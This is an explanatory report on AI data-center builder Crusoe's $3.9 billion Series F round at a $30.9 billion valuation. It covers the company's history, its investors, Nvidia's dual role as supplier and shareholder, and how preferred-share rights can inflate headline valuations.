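# Crusoe's September 2026 funding round at a valuation of about $30.9 billion

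## What is Crusoe, and how did it come to build AI data centers?

Crusoe is a Denver company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and rents out computing power. On 17 September 2026 it announced the initial closing of a $3.9 billion funding round, the first date on which investors in the round buy their shares. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala co-led the round, which valued the company at about $30.9 billion, including the new money. Crusoe began by running computers beside oil wells. It sold that business in 2025, and the operations that investors valued in 2026 date from 2022 or later.

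### Computers at the oil well

Crusoe's founders, Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness, went to high school together. Lochmiller studied mathematics and physics, then computer science with a focus on AI, and worked as a quantitative trader. Cavness came from an oil and gas family and had worked on geothermal projects and in energy banking. They settled on the idea for the company during a hiking trip in 2017 and founded it in Denver a year later, according to *Crusoe*, a profile for investors by Segal, Anderson and Aggarawal (2025). They named it after the castaway Robinson Crusoe because they wanted to use stranded energy.

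An oil well brings up oil, water and natural gas. Trucks can take away the liquids, but the gas needs a pipeline. Where there is none, the operator usually burns the gas at the well, which is called flaring. In an article that Crusoe (2021) reposted, Lochmiller put the American total at roughly 1.4 billion cubic feet a day, about two thirds of it in Texas. Flares don't burn all the methane, and over 20 years the methane that escapes traps about 84 times as much heat as carbon dioxide does.

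In an interview for McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Lochmiller described the founding idea as "why don't we bring a market to the gas?" Crusoe hauled a generator and a shipping container full of computers to the well. The generator ran the computers on gas that the operator would otherwise have flared, so only data had to leave the site. Crusoe named the system Digital Flare Mitigation.

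The computers mined Bitcoin. Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper, so machines around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to its public ledger. Each machine guesses enormous numbers of values until one of them gives a result below a set threshold, and the owner of the winning machine receives newly issued bitcoin. Electricity is the main running cost. Each guess is independent, so no machine has to wait for another, and a container in a North Dakota oil field works about as well as a warehouse in a city. *Bitcoin Mining as Methane Mitigation*, a note from Sacra, which researches private companies, adds that a miner needs no transmission line or local customer because the Bitcoin network pays for the work.

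In *How a natural gas-powered Bitcoin miner became a darling of climate tech* (Brigham, 2024), Cavness said burning the gas was the cheapest way of generating power the company had ever seen, though he would not disclose what Crusoe paid the oil companies. He also said gas was available 98% to 99% of the time at the company's sites.

Crusoe appealed to climate investors because its generators burn methane more completely than a flare does. The company reported that in 2022 it avoided more than 1.6 tons of emissions, in carbon dioxide equivalent, for every ton it produced. That ratio holds only if the operator would otherwise have kept flaring. Deborah Gordon, a methane expert at the think tank RMI, told Brigham that she saw wells with constant flaring as candidates for closure. Compared with closing a well, running Crusoe's generators there would only have added emissions. Cavness answered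 that without Crusoe there would be "a big ball of fire". He was probably right about those sites, given that American oil production was at a record high that year.

### From Bitcoin to GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but AI models turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, became the main supplier to the AI industry. Bitcoin miners use a different kind of chip, built to do only one calculation. Segal and colleagues give this difference as a reason for Crusoe's shift from Bitcoin mining to AI, because an owner of GPUs can rent them to anyone who has work for them.

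In April 2022 Crusoe (2022) announced a test version of a cloud service, which would let customers pay to use its computers over the internet. The service offered two models of Nvidia GPU, and its first small cluster ran in Montana. Cavness later told Brigham that the company had never meant to build its long-term business on Bitcoin alone. The timing supports his claim, since the test came seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the rush for GPUs.

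Crusoe Cloud grew quickly once the AI rush began. The company added sites in Texas and Virginia, and in October 2023 it announced a $200 million loan commitment to buy more chips (Crusoe, 2023). Latitude Media's *The rise of Crusoe and its $600 million bet on AI infrastructure* dates the service's general release to the day of the company's December 2024 funding round, well after customers such as AI start-ups had begun paying for it.

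How fast AI displaced Bitcoin in the company's income is less certain. Cavness told Brigham that nearly all revenue had historically come from cryptocurrency, that AI brought in more than half for the first time in April 2024, and that he expected AI to pass 75% by the end of that year. Sacra's *Crusoe pivots to AI infrastructure* has a slower shift:

| Share of revenue, as estimated by Sacra | 2023 | 2024 |
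|---|---|---|
| AI cloud | about 14% | about 45% |
| Bitcoin mining | about 80% | about 55% |

These accounts do not fit together well. If AI's share of revenue had passed half in April and reached three quarters by December, its share for the whole year would have been above 45%. Cavness could see Crusoe's books, but his 75% was a plan, and Bitcoin's price rose steeply late in 2024, which would have raised mining revenue. Sacra was estimating from outside the company. The safest conclusion is that each business brought in roughly half of Crusoe's revenue in 2024, and that mining brought in most of it in 2023.

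Flared gas still supplied as much as 87% of the company's energy in 2024, according to Segal and colleagues. The comparison is rough because some GPUs also ran on that gas, but it suggests that Crusoe earned a good deal more per unit of electricity from AI than from Bitcoin.

### Why AI needs large buildings

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The GPUs share this work and must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection between two of them delays the rest. Unlike Bitcoin mining, where each guess is separate, training therefore requires thousands of chips to sit close together on a very fast network. Lochmiller described the result to McKinsey as a single computer the size of a data center.

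Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. A request uses far fewer chips than a training run, and requests from different users are independent, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. "You don't actually need an Abilene to do that," Lochmiller told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026, as quoted by Dina. Abilene, Texas, is where Crusoe built its largest campus, a group of data center buildings on one site that share a power supply.

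An AI data center holds rows of metal cabinets, called racks, filled with GPUs. In Crusoe's design, the racks stand in long halls that branch off a central core, which houses the main network equipment and data storage. The rest of the data center is electrical and cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the newer racks run so hot that builders cool them with liquid instead of air.

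The industry measures such a building by the power it can draw, because floor area is a poor guide to what it can do. Lochmiller told McKinsey that a rack in an ordinary cloud data center 15 or 20 years ago used two to four kilowatts, whereas an AI rack uses as much as 140. By his figures, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would supply about a million American homes or, if none of it went to cooling, some 7,000 of those AI racks. Northern Virginia, the densest cluster of data centers in the world, had reached 4.5 gigawatts by the end of 2024, after more than three decades of building.

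Crusoe moved up to this scale in 2024. In July, Crusoe (2024) announced a 200-megawatt data center outside Abilene, with plans for 1.2 gigawatts on the site. Lochmiller says Crusoe won the work after a customer asked for bids on 100 megawatts and 32 providers answered. According to him, the fastest of the others needed more than two and a half years, while Crusoe offered 12 months and finished in 11. This is the company's own account, but it fits its earlier work of finding power in remote places and assembling equipment in factories before shipping it.

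In choosing Abilene, Crusoe again took its computers to the energy. West Texas had more wind power than its transmission lines could carry away, and at the most congested points the price of electricity fell below zero 25% to 30% of the time. This time the computers needed a steady supply, so Crusoe also built a gas plant on the site.

### The sale of the Bitcoin business

On 25 March 2025 Crusoe announced that NYDIG, a New York bitcoin and power company, would buy its entire mining operation, including its flared-gas technology. Crusoe (2025) reported that the operation had more than 425 modular data centers in seven states and Argentina, with over 250 megawatts of capacity, while NYDIG (2025) put the generating equipment at more than 270 megawatts. About 135 employees were to move with the business, roughly a quarter of the 550 reported in Architect Partners' *Crusoe Energy Selling Its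 Bitcoin Mining Unit to NYDIG* (2025). Neither company disclosed the price. The deal still needed regulators' approval in March, but by October Converge Digest's *Crusoe hits $10B valuation to build gigawatt scale AI data centers* was describing the business as already divested.

Bitcoin mining had become a harder business by then. In April 2024 the network halved the reward for each new batch of transactions, as its rules require about every four years. ForkLog's *Crusoe Secures $1.375 Billion for AI Infrastructure Development with OpenAI* lists several other miners that turned toward AI afterwards. The difference in scale was probably reason enough for Crusoe to do so, since all the capacity it had installed in the oil fields since 2018 came to about a fifth of the power planned for Abilene alone.

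Crusoe sold the business that had made it known as a climate start-up and that brought in perhaps half of its 2024 revenue. Older descriptions of the company may therefore be outdated, and comparisons of its revenue before and after 2025 have to account for the sale.

### Leasing buildings and renting chips

Since the sale Crusoe has had two main ways of earning money, and they differ more than the shared word "data center" suggests.

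As a developer, Crusoe finds land and power, puts up a building and leases it to a large company for many years (15, according to Sacra's *Crusoe*). Oracle is the first tenant at Abilene. Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* explains that Crusoe builds and co-owns the site and Oracle leases it. Oracle then rents computing capacity to OpenAI. Oracle is responsible for the GPUs, and it still owes rent if a better chip comes out and the old ones lose their value. A developer's risks are that construction runs late or over budget, or that the tenant eventually can't pay.

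For Crusoe Cloud, Crusoe buys the GPUs itself, installs them in its own building or in rented space, and charges customers for computing time. According to Sacra, customers can pay by the second or commit to terms of six months to three years. Crusoe can raise prices when chips are scarce, but it has to accept lower prices when they are plentiful. It also owns hardware that ages much faster than a building.

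Both businesses need a great deal of money before the first customer pays, and Crusoe has raised it by selling shares and by borrowing.

### Lettered rounds, equity and debt

A private company has no stock market listing, so it sells new shares by negotiating directly with investors, in rounds that are often a year or two apart. The first is usually called the seed round, and later ones are lettered in order, as Series A, Series B and so on. The letters are not a reliable guide to size. Investors in a round pay the same price per share, generally including those who join at a later closing.

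Crusoe raised $4.5 million in its seed round in 2019, according to ForkLog. It raised $350 million in its Series C in 2022 and $600 million in its Series D in December 2024. In October 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced the initial closing of a $1.375 billion Series E. The September 2026 round, its Series F, was nearly three times as large as the Series E.

A company can raise money by selling shares, or equity, which give buyers part ownership and never require repayment, or by taking on debt, which it must repay with interest even if business is bad. Crusoe did both in April 2022, when it sold the $350 million of Series C shares and arranged to borrow up to $155 million for its power equipment at the wells. The $200 million it arranged the following year was asset-backed debt, which gives the lender a claim on particular property if the borrower fails to pay.

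When a company runs short of money, its lenders are paid before its shareholders. Suppose a company pays for a $100 million data center with $80 million of debt and $20 million of equity. If the building turns out to be worth $70 million, the lenders can take all of it and the shareholders get nothing. If it is worth $130 million, the lenders get only their $80 million plus interest, and the shareholders' $20 million becomes about $50 million.

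## Who invested in September 2026, and what is known of the terms?

Crusoe named 38 investors in its Series F but did not publish how much each invested. The press reported the round 11 weeks before the company announced it.

### From talks to an announcement

On 2 July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Crusoe was in talks to raise about $3 billion. Stanciuc (2026) added in *Crusoe reportedly in talks to raise $3 billion, tripling its valuation* that the company had not answered a request for comment, and warned that the valuation could still change before investors signed. Bloomberg reported on 3 September that Crusoe had raised the money, and two weeks later the company gave its own figures.

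| Date in 2026 | Who gave the news | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Bloomberg, from unnamed people | about $3 billion, still in talks | roughly $30 billion | none |
| 3 September | Bloomberg, from unnamed people | more than $3 billion | roughly $30 billion | Atreides, Valor |
| 17 September | Crusoe | $3.9 billion | $30.9 billion | Atreides, Mubadala Capital, Valor |

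The two September figures for the amount raised are compatible, since $3.9 billion is more than $3 billion. But the round probably grew after July. MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation* gives the early September valuation as post-money, which includes the new cash. If the July valuation did too, the extra $0.9 billion of cash accounts for the whole rise from $30 billion to $30.9 billion, and investors bought more shares than first planned at about the same price. This inference is rough because Bloomberg's numbers were round.

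Crusoe described the round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered to buy more shares than the company planned to sell. It used the same word for its Series E in 2025. Companies often say this, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing how much demand they turned away.

Crusoe had raised a total of $2.77 billion by July, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI data center builder Crusoe reportedly raising $3B at $30B valuation*, so the Series F was larger than all its previous funding combined.

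### An initial closing or a finished round?

Crusoe's statement, as Dina relays it, announced only an initial closing of the round. Some coverage treated the round as finished, but the company is the better authority on this point. The Datatech Times' *Crusoe raises $3.9bn Series F at $30.9bn valuation for AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Crusoe "has closed" the round, and ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026), a Russian article based on the Wall Street Journal's interview with Lochmiller, also called it complete.

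The difference affects how much money Crusoe had in hand. At the same stage of the Series E, Crusoe called the amount "anticipated" and the valuation "expected", so the announced amount included money it had not yet received. If the company counted the same way in 2026, it was still waiting for part of the $3.9 billion on 17 September. Dina doesn't say how much had been received by then or give a date for a later closing.

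Reports also differ on which Mubadala entity invested. Mubadala Investment Company is a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Mubadala Capital is its asset management arm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025). Dina names Mubadala Capital as the co-lead. ServerNews and TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026) both name the parent, but they are not independent reports because both drew on the same newspaper interview.

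The investor was very likely Mubadala Capital. The law firm Paul Hastings (2025) advised it under that name when it also co-led the Series E. Mubadala Capital manages money for outside clients as well as for its parent, so its investment in Crusoe may not have come entirely from the government of Abu Dhabi.

News reports in early September described Mubadala Capital as a participant in the round, not a co-lead. HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026), which summarized the Bloomberg and TechCrunch reports, listed only Atreides and Valor as co-leads. Crusoe's later statement names Mubadala Capital as a co-lead too, and the interview with Lochmiller agrees except for the name. Mubadala Capital may have increased its commitment in the two weeks after the early reports, or Bloomberg's sources may have known only part of the deal.

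### The lead investors

A lead investor negotiates the price and terms of a round with the company, and usually buys a large share of the round. Other investors then decide whether to invest on those terms. When several firms lead together, outsiders can't tell which of them did most to set the price.

Atreides Management is a Boston investment firm run by Gavin Baker, who previously managed a large technology fund at Fidelity. It buys shares in listed and private companies. Valor Equity Partners is the Chicago firm of Antonio Gracias, an early backer of Tesla and SpaceX. Hani Barhoush runs Mubadala Capital.

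All three already owned shares in Crusoe. Arabian Business' *Mubadala Capital co-leads $1.375bn Series E funding of AI infrastructure company Crusoe* traces Mubadala's involvement to the Series C in 2022. The statements and reports on the next three rounds show how the main investors' roles changed:

| Investor | Series D, 2024 | Series E, 2025 | Series F, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atreides | not named | participant | co-lead |
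| Valor | participant | co-lead | co-lead |
| Mubadala | participant | co-lead | co-lead |
| Founders Fund | lead | participant | participant |
| Nvidia | participant | participant | participant |
| Fidelity | participant | participant | participant |

Existing shareholders know a company better than newcomers do because they have seen its accounts over several years, and these three were willing to invest more at almost three times the valuation of the previous October. But a higher price also raises the reported value of the shares they already hold. A fund manager reports that value to its clients, and may find it easier to raise its next fund if it has risen. A new investor doesn't get this benefit, so a round led by an outsider is usually a stricter test of what a company is worth.

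Some investors with no earlier stake in Crusoe probably accepted the price. GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and the private equity firm TPG took part in the Series F. Neither Crusoe's Series D announcement (Crusoe, 2024) nor Bloomberg Law's report on the Series E names any of them, although both lists of investors are incomplete.

### Sovereign funds and other investors

Two more sovereign wealth funds joined Mubadala Capital in the round: GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, and the Qatar Investment Authority, which invests wealth that comes largely from natural gas. Such funds suit a company like Crusoe because they can invest very large sums and don't have to return the money by a set date, whereas a typical venture capital fund has to pay back its clients after about ten years. Gulf governments also want income that doesn't depend on oil and gas.

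Three of the 38 investors were state-owned, but their share of the $3.9 billion is unknown. MENA Startup Digest notes that the size of Mubadala Capital's investment was undisclosed, and Dina gives no amounts for the other two funds.

The rights attached to the sovereign funds' shares may matter more than the amounts invested. CFIUS, a United States government committee, can review foreign investments for risks to national security. It can examine any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control and, for certain sensitive businesses, smaller stakes that come with a board seat or access to private technical information. A fund that owns shares but has no say in the company generally avoids this review. Without knowing the terms, we can't tell which kind of stake the sovereign funds hold.

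Mubadala is also connected to Crusoe's business through OpenAI, which uses the Abilene campus. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that has put money into OpenAI. Abu Dhabi therefore has a financial interest in both Crusoe, which built the campus, and OpenAI, whose spending ultimately supports the rent.

Besides GIC, the Qatari fund and TPG, the main participants were Founders Fund, Nvidia and Radical Ventures. Founders Fund is the San Francisco venture firm co-founded by Peter Thiel. Radical Ventures is a Toronto firm that specializes in AI companies.

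Dina counts another 29 investors below these. They include the technology investor Tiger Global, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, and fund managers that mostly buy listed shares, such as Fidelity, Baillie Gifford and ARK Invest. Such fund managers often buy into a private company in the last few years before it goes public, so their presence is consistent with preparations for a listing, but they also invest in companies that stay private for a long time.

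### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia sells GPUs to Crusoe and owns part of it. It has made similar investments in other companies that buy its chips, and critics call the practice circular financing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nvidia buys new shares in a company that rents out GPUs.
2. The company spends the cash on Nvidia's chips.
3. Nvidia records the purchase as revenue. It records its own payment as an investment, so the payment does not reduce its profit.
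4. Investors see rising sales and conclude that demand for AI is strong. Nvidia's shares go up, and so does the value of the company that bought the chips, which can then raise more money and buy more chips.

Borrowing can make the effect larger. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a cloud company. That equity makes lenders feel safer, and they lend the company $300 million with the chips as collateral. The company can then buy $400 million of chips, four times what Nvidia invested.

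None of this does harm if AI users eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. If they don't, the sales in step 3 will have made demand look stronger than it was, and Nvidia will lose both its investment and a customer. Critics point to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent its customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s. Many of those customers went bankrupt after 2000 and never repaid the loans.

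Nvidia responded to the comparison in a November 2025 memo to financial analysts. It wrote that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue, that its investments were small relative to its sales, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from others. The last point is true of Crusoe's Series F, which had 37 other named investors. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the borrowing effect depends on money from outside lenders.

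The size of Nvidia's stake in Crusoe is unknown. Even if Nvidia had paid for the entire Series F and Crusoe had spent all the money on Nvidia's chips, those sales would have been less than 7% of Nvidia's $57 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia presumably invested much less than that, since three other firms led the round. Crusoe's share issue therefore can't have done much to inflate Nvidia's sales by itself, although the critics are concerned with the sum of many such deals.

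Much of Crusoe's spending also goes to companies other than Nvidia. At Abilene, Crusoe pays for buildings and electrical equipment but not for the GPUs. It does buy chips for its cloud service, but Deutscher notes that the service offers chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, as well as from Nvidia.

The criticism is stronger when applied to a common reading of Nvidia's participation as a vote of confidence in Crusoe's price. Nvidia profits when Crusoe buys its chips, whatever happens to Crusoe's shares, so it could rationally pay more for those shares than an investor with nothing to sell. Super Micro Computer, a server maker that Bloomberg Law lists among the Series E investors, was in a similar position in 2025. These suppliers' investments are decent evidence that they expect Crusoe to remain a large customer, but weaker evidence that $30.9 billion was the right valuation.

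SemiAnalysis, also a shareholder, is a research firm that covers chips and data centers and publishes ratings of companies that rent out GPUs. In 2025, before the Series F, it rated Crusoe in the second-highest tier. SemiAnalysis now stands to gain if its readers think well of Crusoe. This doesn't prove that the firm's judgment has changed, but anyone who cites its later work on Crusoe or Crusoe's competitors should mention the shareholding.

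### Terms that remain private

Private companies in the United States don't have to publish the contracts behind a funding round, and Crusoe disclosed little beyond the total, the valuation and the investors' names. Information is missing about what each investor paid, the shares themselves, control of the company and where the money went.

Investors in late rounds usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares held by founders and employees lack. The most common is a liquidation preference. If an investor pays $100 million for shares with a standard preference and someone later buys the company cheaply, the investor can take back $100 million before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Some investors negotiate stronger protection, such as extra shares if the company later lists on the stock market at a lower price. This reduces their risk, which makes a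 high valuation easier to accept. It is not public whether the Series F included any such protection.

It is also unclear whether the new investors gained seats on Crusoe's board. A new director could strengthen either side of a disagreement between the board and Lochmiller over the company's range of businesses. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, as reported by ServerNews, directors were at times unhappy that Crusoe was in so many lines of business at once and suggested narrowing them. Lochmiller replied that selling data centers, GPU time and the output of AI models together shows the company how demand is changing, which helps it build better data centers.

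The $3.9 billion may not all have gone to Crusoe. In large rounds, founders, employees and early investors often sell some of their own shares alongside the new ones, and they receive the money for those shares instead of the company. Companies sometimes include such sales in the headline amount and sometimes announce them separately. Dina doesn't mention any such sales, so it is reasonable to assume the whole sum was new money for Crusoe, but this isn't certain.

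A stock market listing would answer most of these questions, because an American company must file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. The prospectus must identify the company's directors and largest shareholders and describe the rights of each class of shares. According to HedgeCo.Net, Axios reported before the round that Crusoe had met bankers from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and other firms about a possible near-term listing.

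## What does a $30.9 billion valuation measure?

Dina gives the $30.9 billion as a post-money valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the company's total number of shares, including the new ones. Investors agreed to pay $3.9 billion for about an eighth of Crusoe, and the valuation is based on the assumption that the other seven eighths are worth the same per share.

### Price times shares

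Forge's *Crusoe stock*, a page on a marketplace for private-company shares, lists a Series F price of $205.97 and 18.94 million new shares, which are worth $3.9 billion at that price. A valuation of $30.9 billion then implies a total of about 150 million shares. That total normally includes stock options granted to employees and options set aside but not yet granted.

Subtracting the $3.9 billion in new cash from the $30.9 billion valuation gives a pre-money valuation of $27.0 billion. The new shares make up 12.6% of the company ($3.9 billion divided by $30.9 billion).

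Both results assume that the whole $3.9 billion is new cash and that the $30.9 billion includes all of it. Some of the money may have been due after the initial closing. In the Series E, for example, Crusoe expected funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to join later. Some may also have gone to existing shareholders who sold shares. The table shows how each possibility would change the arithmetic, using a hypothetical $0.9 billion.

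| | All new cash | $0.9 billion still to come | $0.9 billion paid to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash Crusoe has received | $3.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $27.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $30.9 billion | $30.0 billion for now | $30.9 billion |
| Stake of the round's investors | 12.6% | 10.0% for now | 12.6% |

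The price per share is the same in every column. Forge's count makes the last column less likely, because 18.94 million newly created shares account for the full $3.9 billion. The count can't show whether Crusoe has sold all of those shares yet, since such counts come from company filings that list how many shares a company may issue.

### Did the value triple?

Crusoe's $30.9 billion valuation is 3.1 times its earlier $10 billion, which seems to fit Stanciuc's description in July of the planned round as "tripling" the valuation. A valuation rises when a company sells more shares, even if the price per share stays the same, but existing shareholders gain only if that price goes up.

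| Round | Amount announced | Post-money valuation | Multiple of previous valuation | Price per share | Multiple of previous price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, April 2022 | $350 million | $1.75 billion | | $29.17 | |
| Series D, December 2024 | $600 million | $2.8 billion | 1.6 | $29.17 | 1.0 |
| Series E, October 2025 | $1.375 billion | more than $10 billion | about 3.6 | $84.01 | 2.9 |
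| Series F, September 2026 | $3.9 billion | $30.9 billion | about 3.1 | $205.97 | 2.45 |

The Series C valuation comes from Pasricha's *Crusoe Energy Valued at $1.75 Billion For Clean Bitcoin Mining*, and the share prices come from Forge. Segal and colleagues give the same Series D share price as Forge, and Hustle Fund, a venture capital firm, gives the same Series E share price as Forge.

The headline valuation can be misleading, as the Series D shows. Crusoe's valuation rose 60% between the Series C in April 2022 and the Series D in December 2024, but its share price did not change. The valuations imply that the number of shares grew from about 60 million to 96 million. An investor who bought in 2022 had no paper gain after more than two and a half years, during which Crusoe had moved into AI and won the Abilene project.

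Some Series D investors paid less than the 2022 price. Forge lists a second class of Series D shares at $23.34, a discount of 20%. Companies often give such a discount to earlier lenders who take shares instead of repayment. Forge doesn't state the reason, but such loans might explain why its Series D total of $727 million is higher than the $600 million Crusoe announced.

The Series F pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash, was $27.0 billion, or 2.7 times the $10 billion Series E valuation of the previous October. That ratio is an upper limit for the gain per share, because Crusoe may have issued other shares between the rounds and described the Series E valuation only as "over" $10 billion.

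The share prices give the actual gain, 2.45 times. If the Series E valuation was exactly $10 billion, the $20.9 billion increase has three parts:

- about $14.5 billion from the higher price of shares that already existed
- $3.9 billion from the Series F shares
- about $2.5 billion from some 12 million other shares added between the rounds, perhaps for employees

So while the valuation tripled, the value of an existing share rose 145% in under 11 months. That is still a very large gain, and it followed a 188% gain between the Series D and the Series E.

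### A price from one negotiation

Crusoe and a few large investors negotiated the Series F price, whereas a listed company's share price comes from many people buying and selling every day. In March Axios (2026) reported that Crusoe was raising money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. That range was $10 billion wide, as much as the whole company's valuation five months earlier. The final figure was near the bottom of the range, or below it if the range excluded the new cash.

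Resales of existing shares provide a partial check on the valuation. On 3 November 2026 Forge estimated the price of a Crusoe share at $223.51, about 9% above the Series F price of $205.97. Before the round, Hustle Fund had noted that resold shares were trading well above the Series E price. Buyers of resold shares therefore don't seem to have thought the Series F price excessive. This is weak evidence, though. Forge rates activity in Crusoe's shares as limited and warns that its estimates may rest on very few trades. Only accredited investors, who must meet tests such as a minimum income or wealth, can buy on Forge. A sale usually takes 45 to 60 days to settle, and Crusoe may have a right to refuse it.

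Forge also shows a valuation of $26.61 billion. This is lower than $30.9 billion probably because Forge used an old share count, not because Crusoe's value fell. Dividing $26.61 billion by Forge's share price gives 119 million shares, about the number implied by the Series E. With 150 million shares, the November price would give a valuation of about $33.5 billion.

A buyer of the whole company would calculate the price differently. It might pay extra for control, but it would pay nothing for options that Crusoe had not granted. It would also have to divide the price among classes of shares with different rights.

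### The right to be repaid first

Investors pay more for a preferred share than for an ordinary, or common, share because preferred shareholders have the right to be repaid first. Multiplying the preferred price by the total number of shares includes the value of that right in every share, even those that lack it.

Suppose a company has 80 common shares and sells 20 preferred shares for $1 million each. It raises $20 million, and its post-money valuation is $100 million. If someone later buys the company, the preferred investors can either take back their $20 million or give up that right and take 20% of the price. Suppose also that the company is equally likely to sell for $150 million or $10 million, and ignore interest.

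| | Sale for $150 million | Sale for $10 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Common shares | $120 million | nothing | $60 million |
| All shares | $150 million | $10 million | $80 million |

The preferred investors paid a fair price, since they put in $20 million and receive $20 million on average. But all the shares together are worth $80 million, not $100 million. A common share is worth $750,000, three quarters of the price of a preferred one. Without the right to be repaid first, the investors would have received only $2 million in the bad outcome, so they would have paid $16 million for their 20%, and the headline valuation would have been the correct $80 million.

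### How large is the error in practice?

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) measured this error for 135 American unicorns, companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The study excluded another 21 that met its criteria for lack of documents. Lawyers and law students read each company's certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out the rights of every class of shares.

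For each class, the authors worked out what its holders would receive at every possible sale price. With standard preferred shares, the newest investors' payoff in a sale is

the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and min(I, X)

where X is the sale price, I is the amount they invested and P is the post-money valuation. The first term is their percentage of the proceeds, and the second is their money back, or as much of it as the sale price covers. In the example above, I is 20 and P is 100, so a sale at 150 pays them 30 and a sale at 10 pays them 10.

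A real company has far more than two possible futures. Gornall and Strebulaev modeled its value as a random path with a volatility of 90% a year, ending in a sale, a stock market listing or a failure after four years on average. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price and solved for the company value at which those investors' expected payoff, discounted to the present, equaled what they had paid.

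In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020, Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value. Shares overvalued by that much are worth about a third less than the headline. For 14 companies, the headline valuation was more than double the fair value. Almost half the sample, 65 companies, had a fair value below $1 billion and so were not unicorns by this measure. The gap was larger for common shares, with the headline price 56% above their value.

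The payments company Square is their main example. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, while the model put its value at $2.2 billion. The new investors had negotiated a guarantee of at least $18.56 worth of stock per share if Square went public. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, so they received $93 million of extra stock. The listing valued Square at $2.66 billion before the new money, much closer to the model's estimate than to the headline. Part of the drop from $6 billion may reflect a fall in Square's value over those 13 months, so the case supports the model but doesn't prove it.

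### Objections to the study

The model depends on assumptions about the future that nobody can check directly. In the 2017 version, where the typical (median) error was 37%, Gornall and Strebulaev changed these assumptions one at a time. The error fell to 30% when they left out options that companies had not yet granted, and to 25% when they added debt equal to a tenth of a company's value, a change relevant to a borrower like Crusoe. It fell to 23% when they assumed that companies always chose between a sale and a listing in the interest of common shareholders, though they considered this unrealistic. Other changes raised the error, and none of the changes came close to eliminating it.

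Venture capitalists object more generally that any single value for a private company is a matter of judgment. In *When Is a "Mark" Not a Mark?*, published on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Kupor (2016) wrote that different accounting methods give different values for the same company, and that only the cash and stock investors finally receive are certain. He wrote this before the study appeared, but his point applies to its fair values as well as to headline valuations. It is a good reason not to take the 48% as exact, but it doesn't justify pricing common shares as if they had the rights of preferred shares.

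Gornall and Strebulaev point out that most mutual funds raise the reported value of all their shares in a company to the latest price, whatever rights those shares carry. Employees often use the same price to estimate what their options are worth. Venture capitalists may not need the study's correction, since 91% of those in a survey it cites thought unicorns were overvalued.

The study's most important limit is its assumption that the newest investors paid a fair price. Its model corrects a headline valuation for the effect of share rights, but not for investors' excessive optimism about the company. If they overpaid for Crusoe, the corrected valuation would still be too high.

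### Crusoe's share rights

Crusoe has not published the full terms of its Series F shares, but Forge lists the main repayment rights. In a sale, Series F investors can take back exactly what they paid before any other shareholder is paid. Their shares are "non-participating", so they must choose between this repayment and their percentage of the sale proceeds. Preferred shares from earlier rounds have the same right but rank behind newer ones. Together these claims total about $6.5 billion and rank ahead of the common shares.

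If a sale of Crusoe left $15 billion for shareholders after its debts were repaid, the Series F investors' percentage of that would be worth $1.9 billion, so they would take back their $3.9 billion instead. The other $11.1 billion would come to about $85 for each remaining share, compared with $206 for each Series F share. If the sale left more than $30.9 billion, the Series F investors would get more by taking their percentage, and every share would receive about the same amount.

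In a stock market listing, by contrast, preferred shares usually turn into common shares automatically, and their holders lose the right to be repaid first unless they have negotiated protection against a low price. In the study, 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return in a listing, and 24% had let them block a listing priced below what they had paid. Forge doesn't show whether Crusoe agreed to either term. Gornall and Strebulaev note that companies also sign side letters with particular investors, which don't appear in public filings.

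The study still allows a rough estimate for Crusoe. Its simplest model company sold 10% of its shares on standard terms, and its headline valuation was 30% too high. When the new investors ranked ahead of everyone else, as they do at Crusoe, the valuation was 36% too high. If Crusoe's valuation is inflated by the same 36%, its shares would be worth about $22.7 billion in total.

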